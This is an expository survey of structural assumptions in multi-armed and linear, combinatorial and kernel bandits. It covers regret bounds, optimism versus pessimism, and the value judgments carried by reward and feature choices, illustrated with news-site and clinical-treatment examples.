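# Structural assumptions for learning in huge action spaces, and the value judgments they carry

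## Why a learner facing many actions must make assumptions

In the theory of sequential decision-making, a structural assumption specifies how the rewards of different actions relate to one another. A learning algorithm needs one when it has far more possible actions than chances to try them. The assumption lets it rank the many actions it will never try, using a small amount of data on others.

### The bandit problem and regret

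The simplest setting where this happens is the bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the problem to a 1933 article by William Thompson, who wanted to shift patients in medical trials towards the better treatment while the trial was still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

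*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as an example throughout. When a visitor arrives, the site displays one headline, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site gets no feedback on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can see from the evening prices how every other stock would have done. Often the site has some information about the visitor beforehand, such as location, which is called context. A learner with context looks for a policy, a rule that maps each context to an action, because different readers may prefer different headlines.

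The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost against always choosing the best action. Write μ(a) for the average reward of action a, μ* for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the action chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best headline draws clicks from 10% of visitors, showing a thousand visitors one that draws 4% adds 60 clicks to the regret. In most theorems, a learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

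### When actions outnumber rounds

For a learner that assumes nothing about how the average rewards of the K actions relate, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(KT). *Bandits on Graphs and Structures* (Valko, 2016) states a lower bound due to Auer and colleagues: for any K ≥ 2, some reward distributions force an expected regret of at least (1/20)·min{√(KT), T}. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) reports that the MOSS algorithm keeps regret below a constant multiple of √(KT) whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1.

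*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a short argument for why a learner facing many actions must make assumptions. If a learner chooses among K actions over T rounds, it tries at least one of them no more than T/K times. In general, n tosses of a coin are too few to reliably distinguish a heads probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + 1/√n, so T/K trials can't reliably reveal a difference of √(K/T). Suppose this rarely tried action pays off with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), and every other action with probability 1/2. The learner then loses about √(K/T) per round, or about √(KT) in total.

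This bound stops being useful when there are too many actions. Suppose a site has a million visitors. With 20 headlines, √(KT) is about 4,500 clicks, or less than half a click per hundred visitors. Now suppose the site fills five slots on its front page from a pool of 100 articles, and each selection of five counts as one action with a reward between 0 and 1. There are 75,287,520 selections, so √(KT) is roughly 8.7 million. But regret cannot exceed T, which is one million, even if the learner picks the worst selection every time, so the upper bound guarantees nothing. The lower bound still applies. Once K reaches T, it equals T/20, so no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below a twentieth of a unit per visitor.

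Valko thinks that learners in advertising and recommendation usually have too few rounds to try each option even once. Yet many bandit algorithms start by trying every option. A film service that used such an algorithm would ask a new user to rate the whole catalogue before it recommended anything.

### The needle in a haystack

In the worst case, one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Even without noise, when a single trial reveals an action's value, the learner has to search. If it tries the actions in random order, the rewarding action is equally likely to be in any position, so the average number of queries is (1 + 2 + … + K)/K = (K+1)/2. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives this figure as the best that any learner can achieve against the least favourable placement. (Strictly, a learner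 that infers the last position by elimination saves another 1/K of a query.) With a million actions, the search takes about 500,000 queries on average, because each 0 rules out one action and gives no information about which of the others has the reward.

With infinitely many actions the search need never end. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, turn this observation into an exact test of which assumptions are strong enough. Let F be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. Before seeing any data, choose a lottery p over the actions. Then let an opponent pick the function in F that is worst for p, and ask how likely one draw from p is to land within α of the best action:

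γ(α) = sup over p of inf over f in F of P(best value of f − f(a) ≤ α), with a drawn from p.

Hanneke and Wang showed in earlier work that when the reward function stays fixed from round to round and the noise can be arbitrary, regret can grow more slowly than T exactly when γ(α) is positive for every α between 0 and 1. Their 2026 theorem covers an opponent who may change the function every round, and it applies the same test to the set of all weighted averages of functions in F. If the action set is infinite and F contains every function with a spike at a single action, the opponent can always put the spike where the lottery has almost no probability, so γ is zero and learning is impossible. With K actions, a uniform lottery makes γ at least 1/K, which is positive but tiny when K is huge.

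By this test, a learner can also succeed without assuming that some actions are similar, provided good actions are common. Hanneke and Wang give the example of all functions that assign reward 1 to half of the interval from 0 to 1 and reward 0 to the other half. A random draw has reward 1 half the time. But that good actions are common is also an assumption, and a fragile one. An opponent who alternates between two such functions can make the average reward 1 at a single point and 1/2 everywhere else, so the learner must again find one best action among infinitely many.

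### What structure buys

If the front page has five slots and a pool of only 20 articles, there are 15,504 possible selections. A learner that treats them as unrelated could need 7,752 queries on average to find the only one that gives a reward. But if each article has a fixed value and the reward of a selection is the sum of its five values, the problem depends on only 20 unknown numbers. Without noise, 20 well-chosen selections give 20 linear equations that determine these numbers, and the learner can then compute the reward of the other 15,484 selections without displaying them.

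The saving depends on the sum assumption, which is a strong one. If replacing article A with article B raises the reward by 0.1 in one selection, the assumption implies the same gain in all 3,060 selections where that swap is possible, including those where B repeats a story already covered in another slot. Most editors would expect no gain in those cases.

The theory describes such commitments with a few standard terms. A feature map φ assigns to each action a a list of d numbers, φ(a). On the front page d is 20, and φ(a) has a 1 for each article in the selection and a 0 for each article left out. With contexts, the map describes the pair of visitor and action. A structural assumption then restricts the true reward function to some class F, for instance all functions of the form φ(a)·θ, where θ is an unknown list of d weights. Realizability is the assumption that the true function really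 does belong to F. If it does not, the model suffers from misspecification, and ε measures how badly: it is the largest gap, over all actions, between the true rewards and the best function in F. (The loss that results can be a good deal larger than ε itself.)

Four families of assumption cover most of the literature:

- Linear models make reward a weighted sum of features, so that the difficulty depends on the number of features d instead of the number of actions.
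- Under smoothness assumptions, similar actions have similar rewards, with similarity given by a distance, a graph or a kernel (a function that states how strongly the rewards of two actions go together).
- Low-rank models apply to large tables, such as users against films, and assume that a few hidden factors are enough to rebuild every entry.
- Combinatorial models treat an action as a set or path made of shared parts whose contributions add up, as with the five articles.

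These families overlap. The front page, for example, is both linear and combinatorial. They also work at scale. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) calls unstructured problems generally intractable because of the needle in the haystack, but reports state-of-the-art results for a linear method on an Amazon dataset with nearly three million categories. For infinite action sets, *Exploration Unbound* (2024) identifies Lipschitz continuity as the key ingredient in much earlier work. Under this smoothness condition, the reward can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two actions. The condition passes Hanneke and Wang's test on any closed and bounded region of ordinary space, because a fine enough finite grid of actions always has a point close to the best one.

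*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single number verifiable from finitely many actions and functions can measure how much structure a learner needs. The VC dimension is such a number for learning to classify from examples. The proof takes an arbitrarily rich class of reward functions and changes the reward of one action so that it encodes the identity of the best action. The learner then needs only two queries, one to read the code and one to check the action it identifies. This assumption would be implausible for a news site, but like linearity, it lets one trial inform beliefs about other actions. The paper also describes classes that can be learned with one query when there is no noise, but become unlearnable when the observations carry Gaussian noise of variance 1.

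### Optimism and pessimism about untried actions

Even when its assumptions are correct, the learner only has estimates of each action's reward, so it needs a rule for handling uncertainty. The usual approach is to put a confidence interval around each estimate. For an action with n trials and an observed average reward of m, Lattimore and Szepesvári put the upper end at m + √(2 log(1/δ)/n), where δ is a small probability of error. The lower end has a minus sign instead of the plus. Optimism means choosing the action with the highest upper end, which favours uncertain actions, while pessimism means choosing the one with the highest lower end, which avoids them.

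Both rules fail most clearly when a learner starts with data collected by an earlier policy. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, consider data that cover every action but one. An optimistic learner with only one round to play tries the unexplored action, however good the known ones are. A pessimistic learner may never discover that an action is good if the old data neglected it. The better choice depends largely on coverage, which is how much probability the earlier policy gave to good actions. Sentenac and colleagues favour pessimism when coverage is good and few rounds remain, and optimism over long horizons. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) likewise notes that optimism may have the advantage when the earlier policy seldom tried the good actions.

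Without structure, neither rule is much use when K exceeds T. An untried action has no data, so its upper end is infinite, and the optimistic learner uses all T rounds on first trials. The pessimistic learner stays with actions it has already tried. A structural assumption gives untried actions finite intervals. For example, a front-page selection may never have appeared, but if its five articles have each appeared many times in other selections, its interval is narrow (in linear models it comes from a confidence ellipsoid around the unknown weights). The pessimistic learner can now choose that selection, and the optimistic learner can rule it out permanently, even though neither has tried it.

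### Two senses of value content

A structural assumption's value content is the set of judgments it carries about what is good, what is safe and what error is acceptable. The term covers two things that are easy to confuse.

A structural assumption is partly a prediction. Given some data, it implies a reward for every untried action, and hence whether the action is good or safe enough to try. Trying the action would give evidence for or against the prediction, but the prediction also affects which actions the learner tries. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that if Netflix never recommends a certain film, few people will watch it and data about it will stay scarce. A prediction that is too high tends to be corrected, because the learner acts on it and sees a poor reward, but one that is too low can persist indefinitely, particularly if the interval around it is narrow.

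People who adopt the assumption also make normative choices, starting with what counts as reward. In Slivkins's list of applications, reward is clicks for a news site, revenue for an advertiser, and whether the user follows the recommendation for a recommender system. Lattimore and Szepesvári concede that the real objective is rarely just clicks, and mention user satisfaction, diversity, freshness and fairness. A linear model of clicks could satisfy realizability exactly and still put a misleading headline at the top of the page. More data on clicks would not reveal a mistake, because the model would be predicting clicks correctly.

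The feature map involves both senses. If a site describes articles only by topic and length, the learner predicts the same reward for an accurate article and a false one with the same topic and length. This is a prediction about clicks, which may well be right, but it is also a decision that the learner should ignore accuracy. Philosophers dispute whether even the prediction can be free of value judgments, but the distinction is still useful because we can test a prediction by trying the action, while we have to argue about a choice of reward in other ways.

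Designers also choose which errors to tolerate. The measure ε treats a gap of 0.1 on a harmless action the same as a gap of 0.1 on a dangerous one. Optimism risks giving today's visitors or patients worse actions to gain information that benefits later ones, while pessimism may deny the later ones a better action. Designers choose the benchmark too. For problems without usable structure, Zhu weakens the definition of regret by comparing the learner with a distribution spread over many actions instead of with the single best one. This makes the problem manageable because the learner no longer has to find the best action. On a news site, the weaker standard loses some clicks, but in a drug trial with one effective compound among thousands, a learner could meet it without ever finding that compound.

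## Theorems for actions made of shared parts: linear and combinatorial bandits

A doctor who may prescribe any subset of 20 drugs has 1,048,576 options, including prescribing nothing. If the drugs' effects add together, the doctor only has to learn 20 numbers. The linear bandit is the general model for learning under this kind of assumption, and in it the learner sees one total reward per round. In the most common kind of combinatorial bandit, the learner also sees the reward from each chosen part.

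### Estimating the weights

In a linear bandit, the reward in round t is

y_t = φ(a_t)·θ + η_t,

where θ is the unknown list of d weights and η_t is noise that averages zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, developed the standard algorithm, OFUL (short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear"). They allow the set of available actions to change every round and to be infinite. In return, they require θ to have a length of at most some known number S, and the noise to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

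The learner summarises its past actions in a d × d matrix,

V = λI + φ(a_1)φ(a_1)ᵀ + … + φ(a_t)φ(a_t)ᵀ,

which records how much data it has on each feature and each mix of features. It then computes the ridge estimate of the weights,

θ̂ = V⁻¹[y_1φ(a_1) + … + y_tφ(a_t)].

Apart from λ, this is ordinary least squares. The ridge parameter λ is a positive number that makes V invertible before the learner has tried every feature and pulls all the weights towards zero. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, point out that the same formula can be read as the mean of a Bayesian posterior over the weights, which is normal with covariance V⁻¹ when λ = 1. On that reading, using the formula means assuming, before seeing any data, that each feature's weight is probably close to zero.

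How uncertain the learner is about an action depends on the action's features:

w(a) = √(φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ(a)).

This number is small when the learner has plenty of data in the direction of φ(a), even if it has never tried a itself. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂ in every round. The ellipsoid consists of all θ for which

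√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, with β = σ√(2 log(√(det V) / (λ^(d/2)·δ))) + S√λ.

The true average reward of every action therefore lies within β·w(a) of its estimate φ(a)·θ̂. One statement about θ covers all the actions, so the learner does not have to widen its intervals as the number of actions grows.

The proof is difficult because the learner picks its actions in response to earlier noise, so its observations are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that made a mistake at this step, including the one by Li and colleagues. Their argument uses a martingale inequality, a bound on sums in which each new term averages zero given everything that came before, and it holds however the learner chooses its actions.

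### The optimistic choice rule

OFUL searches for the action and the weights within the ellipsoid that together give the highest predicted reward. This is equivalent to choosing the action with the highest φ(a)·θ̂ + β·w(a). LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, uses the same formula but replaces β with a constant α that the designer can tune. In its basic version, each article has its own weights, so readers' responses to one article help predict how other readers will respond to it, but not how they will respond to other articles. A hybrid version adds weights that all articles share.

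Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records of more than 33 million events from the Yahoo front page, using traffic for which Yahoo had chosen articles at random. It earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without context, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer. A linear model only has to rank articles well to achieve this, so the result is weak evidence that clicks are linear in the features. The gain comes from generalizing across readers with similar features. In the paper's example, a male teenager is much more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. If the features include age and sex, the learner can apply what it learned from some teenage boys to all the others.

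### Two treatments and an untried combination

Suppose a clinic has treatment A, with features (1,0) and mean reward 0.6, and treatment B, with features (0,1) and mean reward 0.5. A patient could also receive both, an action with features (1,1), but nobody has tried this. Let the ridge parameter and the interval multiplier both be 1, and for simplicity, assume every observed reward equals its mean.

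After one trial of each treatment, V has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The estimated weights are 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.5/2 = 0.25, half the observed rewards, because the ridge parameter acts like one extra trial of each treatment with reward zero. The interval's half-width is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 for each single treatment and √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 for the combination. After 100 trials of each treatment, the diagonal entries are 101, the estimated weights are 60/101 and 50/101, and the half-widths shrink to √(1/101) and √(2/101), respectively.

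| Trials of each treatment | Action | Estimate | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 ± 0.71 | 1.01 | −0.41 |
| 1 | B | 0.25 ± 0.71 | 0.96 | −0.46 |
| 1 | A and B | 0.55 ± 1.00 | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| 100 | A | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | B | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 100 | A and B | 1.09 ± 0.14 | 1.23 | 0.95 |

After one trial of each treatment, an optimistic learner gives the next patient the combination, while a pessimistic learner narrowly prefers A. The pessimist switches to the combination after two trials of each, when the scores are −0.08 for the combination and −0.18 for A. After 100 trials of each, the scores are 0.95 and 0.49. These scores use a multiplier of 1, which is lower than the theory requires. With σ = 1/2, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the required multiplier β is about 2.95 after 100 trials of each, and the pessimist still prefers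 the combination, by 0.67 to 0.30.

None of these 200 trials is evidence about giving A and B together. The data would be the same if the two treatments were helpful separately and lethal together. The interval from 0.95 to 1.23 excludes that possibility only because the model assumes additivity, which makes the reward of (1,1) the sum of the two weights. More trials of the single treatments would only narrow the interval around that sum, making the learner more confident about a combination it has not tested.

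The optimistic learner would at least discover that the combination is harmful, but only by harming a patient. Suppose it tries the combination in round three and sees a reward of −1. The model can fit this result only by changing the weights of A and B, so the estimate for A drops from 0.30 to −0.09, even though A's only trial on its own went well.

If the reward is a probability of recovery, the estimate of 1.09 cannot be right, since no probability exceeds 1. A common repair is the generalized linear bandit, which passes φ(a)·θ through a known increasing function. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) gives a short history of these models. If the clinic uses the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, a mean of 0.6 corresponds to a weight of about 0.41 and a mean of 0.5 to a weight of zero. The combination then has an estimated mean of 0.6, no better than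 A alone. So the same records favour the combination under the linear model but give no reason to prefer it under the logistic one. In both models, adding a treatment with a positive weight can never lower the expected reward.

Under the linear model, if all 20 of the doctor's drugs have positive weights, the best prescription is all 20 at once, even though there are 190 pairs that could interact. Only the list of permitted actions rules this prescription out. A designer who knows that a pair is dangerous has to remove every prescription containing it from the list or give the pair its own feature.

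Additivity is a stronger assumption in some domains than in others. The time a driver needs for a route is, by definition, the sum of the times for its roads. For drugs, additivity is an empirical claim about every combination, and trials that test one drug at a time cannot support it.

### Properties without a feature

The combination in the example is risky because A and B are given together, and the feature map has no feature for that. The model also can't represent the effect of any other property the feature map leaves out. Two actions with the same φ(a) get the same estimate and the same interval, because the learner counts trials of one as trials of the other. For instance, giving A and B in the same hour and giving them a week apart are both encoded as (1,1), so the timing can't affect the model's predictions.

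Leaving a feature out is different from having no data on it. Suppose the clinic adds a third feature for a new treatment C. Before any trials, the estimated weight of C is 0 and its half-width is 1, so a pessimistic learner has a reason to avoid C. A property with no feature also adds 0 to the estimate, but it adds nothing to the width, because the learner's uncertainty covers only the weights of the features it has. Pessimism about those weights therefore gives the learner no reason to avoid actions with the missing property.

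Prescribing nothing has features (0,0), so the model predicts a reward of exactly 0 with an interval of width 0. But if 40% of patients recover without treatment, then A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1. The additive prediction for the combination should be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, but the model without a baseline counts the spontaneous recoveries twice and predicts 1.1. The usual remedy is to add a feature that equals 1 for every action.

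Sometimes the designer has the right features but the learner cannot see all of them. Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions*, study a learner that sees each entry of each action's feature list with probability p. Without further structure, its regret must grow in proportion to T, as if it were not learning at all. They restore a √T rate by assuming that the feature lists vary in only a few directions, which lets the learner estimate the missing entries. Their learner knows which entries are missing, which it would not know if the designer had never thought of the feature.

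### Why regret grows like d√T

When a linear model is correct, it can be used to estimate the rewards of untried actions, which leads to a regret bound that does not depend on K. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that λ is at least 1. If θ lies inside the ellipsoid, which it does except with small probability δ, the bound follows in three steps.

1. The optimistic score of the chosen action is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, because otherwise the learner would have chosen the best action. The true reward of the chosen action is at most 2β·w(a_t) below its optimistic score. So the learner loses at most 2β·w(a_t) in round t, and it can only lose much when it was very uncertain about the action it chose.
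2. Each trial reduces this uncertainty. It multiplies the determinant of V, which measures the total amount of data in all directions, by 1 + w(a_t)². If every feature list has length at most L, the determinant after T rounds is at most (λ + TL²/d)^d. The sum of the w(a_t)² terms, each capped at 1, is therefore at most 2d·log(1 + TL²/(λd)).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total loss is at most √T times the square root of the sum of the squared losses. This gives R(T) ≤ β·√(8dT·log(1 + TL²/(λd))).

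The sum in step 2 contributes one factor of √d because the learner has d directions to learn about. β contributes another because it grows like √(d log T) for an ellipsoid in d dimensions. Together they give d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't use the number of actions or require the learner to have tried the best one.

On the front page with 100 articles and five slots, d is 100, so for a million visitors d√T is 100,000, compared with 8.7 million for a learner that treats the 75 million selections as unrelated. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are not small. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the full bound for this page exceeds T at a million visitors and only drops below it at around ten million. The theorem is therefore better for understanding how regret scales than for forecasting regret on a particular site.

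No algorithm can improve on d√T for every action set. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* credits the matching lower bound to Dani and colleagues in 2008. Some improvement is possible for finite menus of K actions, where the regret depends weakly on K. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) allows these menus to change in response to the learner's earlier choices. It proves that when K is at least d, the best possible regret is of order d^(3/4)·√T·(log K)^(1/4), up to logarithms in d and T. For the front page, this improves on d√T by a factor of about 1.5. The new algorithms must track exponentially many candidates, and it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can match their regret.

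A large K still increases computation, because the learner has to find the action with the highest score. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce this computation by repeating the search for optimistic weights only when the determinant of V has grown by a constant factor, which happens about log T times. In their two-dimensional experiment, this took about 350 times less computation and gave similar regret.

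### Seeing the reward of each part

In a combinatorial bandit with d parts, an action is a permitted set of at most m parts, and its reward is the sum of their rewards. Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner sees the reward of each part it chose. A news site gets this feedback because it knows which of the five articles the visitor clicked, but the clinic sees only one outcome for a patient who took both treatments.

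The best-known algorithm, CUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each part and chooses the permitted set whose upper bounds have the highest sum. On the front page, this means showing the five articles with the highest upper bounds, so the site never has to list all 75 million selections. For routes through a network, a shortest-path algorithm can find the best route without listing them all. Valko describes a wider class of problems, the polymatroids, in which a simple greedy search finds the best set. This class includes some versions of recommending diverse items, so shared structure need not mean simply adding up the values of the parts.

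*Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2014) proves that an algorithm of this type has regret of order at most √(mdT log T). If the best action beats the next best by a margin Δ, the bound becomes md·log(T)/Δ. No algorithm can do better than order √(mdT) in the worst case. If the front page can earn up to five clicks per visitor, √(mdT) is about 22,400 lost clicks for a million visitors, or one per 45 visitors.

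*Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the remaining gap, a factor of √(log T), with an algorithm called CMOSS. CUCB adds √(3 log t/(2n)) to the average reward of a part with n trials, so the bonus grows while the part goes unused. CMOSS instead adds √(log(mT/(dn))/n), and adds nothing once n exceeds mT/d. On the front page, an article gets no bonus after 50,000 displays. The regret of CMOSS is of order (log m)²·√(mdT). With m = 5, T = 1,000,000 and logarithms in base 2, (log m)² is about 5.4 and the √(log T) it replaces is about 4.5, so apart from constants the new guarantee is better only over longer runs. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, though, CMOSS had clearly lower regret than CUCB after enough rounds and took only slightly longer to compute.

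CMOSS achieves this by letting its intervals fail more often than CUCB's. Ye and colleagues show that these failures add little regret on average, which is enough to bound total regret. That guarantee is too weak for someone who needs to rely on the interval for a particular part, for instance to decide whether a treatment is safe.

Nakamura, Kuroki and Chen (2025), in *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem*, extend the model from sets to quantities, such as the number of trucks on each route or copies of each advertisement on a page. All trucks on a route have the same average cost, so treating each truck as a separate part would waste data, and their method avoids this. It can handle some nonlinear objectives, but in their transport and advertising examples the total is linear in the quantities. Each additional truck on a route therefore costs as much as the first, and each additional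 copy of an advertisement earns as much as the first. In medicine, the same assumption would mean that doubling a dose doubles its benefit.

### Correlated parts

The factor m in √(mdT) reflects a worst case in which the rewards of all of an action's parts rise and fall together. If the rewards of five articles each have a variance of 1/4, their sum has a variance of 1.25 when they are uncorrelated, but 6.25 when they are perfectly correlated. *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse outcomes* (Perrault, Perchet and Valko, 2020) proves a lower bound that depends on the covariances between the parts' rewards. In its construction, the number of trials a learner needs to tell two actions apart is proportional to the variance of the sum, so five perfectly correlated articles would require five times as many trials as five uncorrelated ones.

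An earlier algorithm could exploit weak correlation only if the designer supplied a matrix that bounded it. Perrault and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic, so their algorithm, ESCB-C, estimates the covariances from data. Another option is to ask a language model for the covariances before any data exist. Perrault and colleagues also show that the usual bounds can be misleading. If each visitor wants exactly one of 1,000 equally popular items, the variance of each item's reward is about 0.001, but the cruder measure of spread used in earlier analyses is at least 0.07.

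*Towards Efficient and Optimal Covariance-Adaptive Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Zhou, Gaillard and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret of a related algorithm, OLS-UCB-C, without any condition on the margin Δ. For each action containing part i, the variance of i is added to its positive covariances with the action's other parts, and s_i is the largest such total over all permitted actions. The regret bound is of order √(T·(s_1 + … + s_d)), up to logarithms, and a lower bound of nearly the same form shows that this is close to optimal. On the front page, with a variance of 1/4 for each article, the expression is 5,000 if the articles are uncorrelated and about 11,200 if they are perfectly correlated.

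OLS-UCB-C has to score every permitted action in every round, which is impossible for 75 million selections on a busy site. Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, COS-V, avoids this by drawing random weights and solving a single optimisation problem, but it uses only the variances. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) presents covariance-adaptive algorithms that solve the optimisation problem only rarely.

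A learner that estimates covariances still assumes that parts do not interact. Covariance describes whether two parts tend to have high rewards in the same rounds, for example because some visitors click on everything. An interaction means that choosing one part changes the average reward of another. Zhou and colleagues rule out interactions by assuming that the rewards of all d parts in a round are independent of the action, so the average reward of a set is the sum of its parts' averages, whatever the covariances are.

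With semi-bandit feedback, the learner often has the data to check whether one part affects another's reward. OLS-UCB-C begins by trying every pair of parts that can occur together. On the front page, after enough displays of articles A and B together, one could tell from its records whether A gets fewer clicks beside B. But the algorithm averages A's clicks over all the selections that contained it, and predicts that same average for A beside B.

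## Theorems for similar actions: smoothness and kernels

Many choices, such as the dose of a single drug, do not divide into parts. Doses lie on a scale, and it is natural to assume that 10 milligrams and 11 milligrams have nearly the same effect. Smoothness assumptions make this idea precise, so a learner can draw conclusions about infinitely many untried actions from a few tried ones.

### Lipschitz bandits

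The simplest smoothness assumption is the Lipschitz condition,

|f(a) − f(a')| ≤ L·dist(a, a'),

where f(a) is the average reward of action a, dist is the distance between two actions, and L is a fixed number. If 10 milligrams has an average reward of 0.6 and L is 0.05 per milligram, then the reward of 12 milligrams must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of 20 milligrams between 0.1 and 1.1.

*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) sets out the standard way to use this condition when actions are points in a d-dimensional unit cube and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

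1. Cut each side of the cube into m equal pieces, which gives m^d cells. Treat each cell as one action, and play it by choosing a random point inside it.
2. Rewards within a cell differ from the cell's average by at most L/m, so the best cell is at most L/m worse than the best action. Over T rounds, this costs at most TL/m.
3. A good algorithm for unrelated actions loses at most 2√(2T·m^d) against the best cell.
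4. Smaller cells reduce the first loss but increase the second. The two balance when m is about L^(2/(d+2))·T^(1/(d+2)), and the total regret is then of order L^(d/(d+2))·T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

For a million rounds with d = 1 and L = 1, this gives 100 cells, a loss of at most 10,000 from using cells, and a loss of at most 28,300 from learning which cell is best. (Choosing m this way requires knowing L, though Bubeck and colleagues also give a method that estimates it first.)

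Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for large enough T, any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least 0.15 times the expression in step 4, so no algorithm can do much better. The rate worsens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows, because the Lipschitz condition allows a small peak anywhere in the cube and the learner has to check every neighbourhood for it. With ten dimensions and L = 1, T^((d+1)/(d+2)) is about 316,000 for a million rounds.

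### Gaussian processes and kernels

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) argues that linearity is often too strict an assumption and the Lipschitz condition too coarse. It uses Gaussian processes instead, which allow finer control over the reward function's smoothness. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of actions are jointly normal. Before any data, each reward usually has mean 0, and the kernel k(a, a') gives the covariance between the rewards of a and a'. If every reward has variance 1, a kernel value near 1 means two rewards are almost certainly close together, and a value of 0 means one gives no information about the other.

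Two kernels dominate the literature. The squared exponential kernel is

k(a, a') = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the actions and ℓ is the length scale. The Matérn kernel also has a smoothness order ν. For ν = 1/2, it equals exp(−r/ℓ), and the functions it describes are continuous but jagged. As ν increases, the functions become smoother, and the kernel approaches the squared exponential, whose functions have derivatives of every order.

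After t trials with observed rewards y, the distribution of f(a) is again normal, with mean and variance

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y,

s²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k(a).

Here k(a) lists the kernel values between a and each tried action, G is the table of kernel values between the tried actions, and σ² is the noise variance. The prediction μ(a) is a weighted sum of observed rewards. The uncertainty s(a) depends on which actions the learner has tried but not on the rewards it saw, so a surprising reward changes the predictions without widening any interval.

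If the kernel is φ(a)·φ(a'), these formulas give the ridge estimate of a linear bandit. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels correspond to infinitely many features, so the learner can't estimate the weights one by one. It can still use the formulas, because they depend on the features only through kernel values between pairs of actions.

Most of the theorems assume that the reward function is fixed, rather than drawn at random, and that its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most some number B. The RKHS of a kernel k consists of weighted sums of kernel curves centred on various actions, f(a) = Σ c_i·k(a_i, a), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(a_i, a_j). A function that rises and falls sharply over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign, which make its norm large. Srinivas and colleagues point out that for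 most common kernels, functions in this space can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The restriction on reward functions therefore comes from the bound B, while the kernel determines which functions have a large norm.

### GP-UCB and information gain

Srinivas and colleagues' algorithm, GP-UCB, chooses the action with the highest μ(a) + √β·s(a). This is the optimistic rule of linear bandits with a kernel in place of the features. They explain that both terms are necessary because a learner that maximises only s(a) wastes trials on reducing uncertainty about poor actions, while one that maximises only μ(a) tends to get stuck at a local peak. On temperature readings from 46 sensors at a research laboratory, GP-UCB compared favourably with existing heuristics for finding the hottest spot.

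The regret bounds for linear bandits depend on the number of features, which is now infinite. Srinivas and colleagues replace it with the maximum information gain γ_T, the largest value that

½ log det(I + G/σ²)

can take for any T trials. This quantity measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about f. Suppose k(a, a) = 1 for every action. Then T trials of one action give ½ log(1 + T/σ²), while T trials spread evenly over K unrelated actions give K times ½ log(1 + T/(Kσ²)). So γ_T is roughly the number of separate things the learner could find out in T rounds, multiplied by a logarithm.

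The regret proof follows the one for linear bandits, except that the sum of the s(a_t)² terms is bounded by a constant times γ_T. The resulting regret bound is of order √(Tβγ_T). If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process and the set of actions is finite, β needs to grow only logarithmically. If f is a fixed function with bounded norm, the usual analysis requires β of order γ_T, which gives the weaker bound γ_T·√T.

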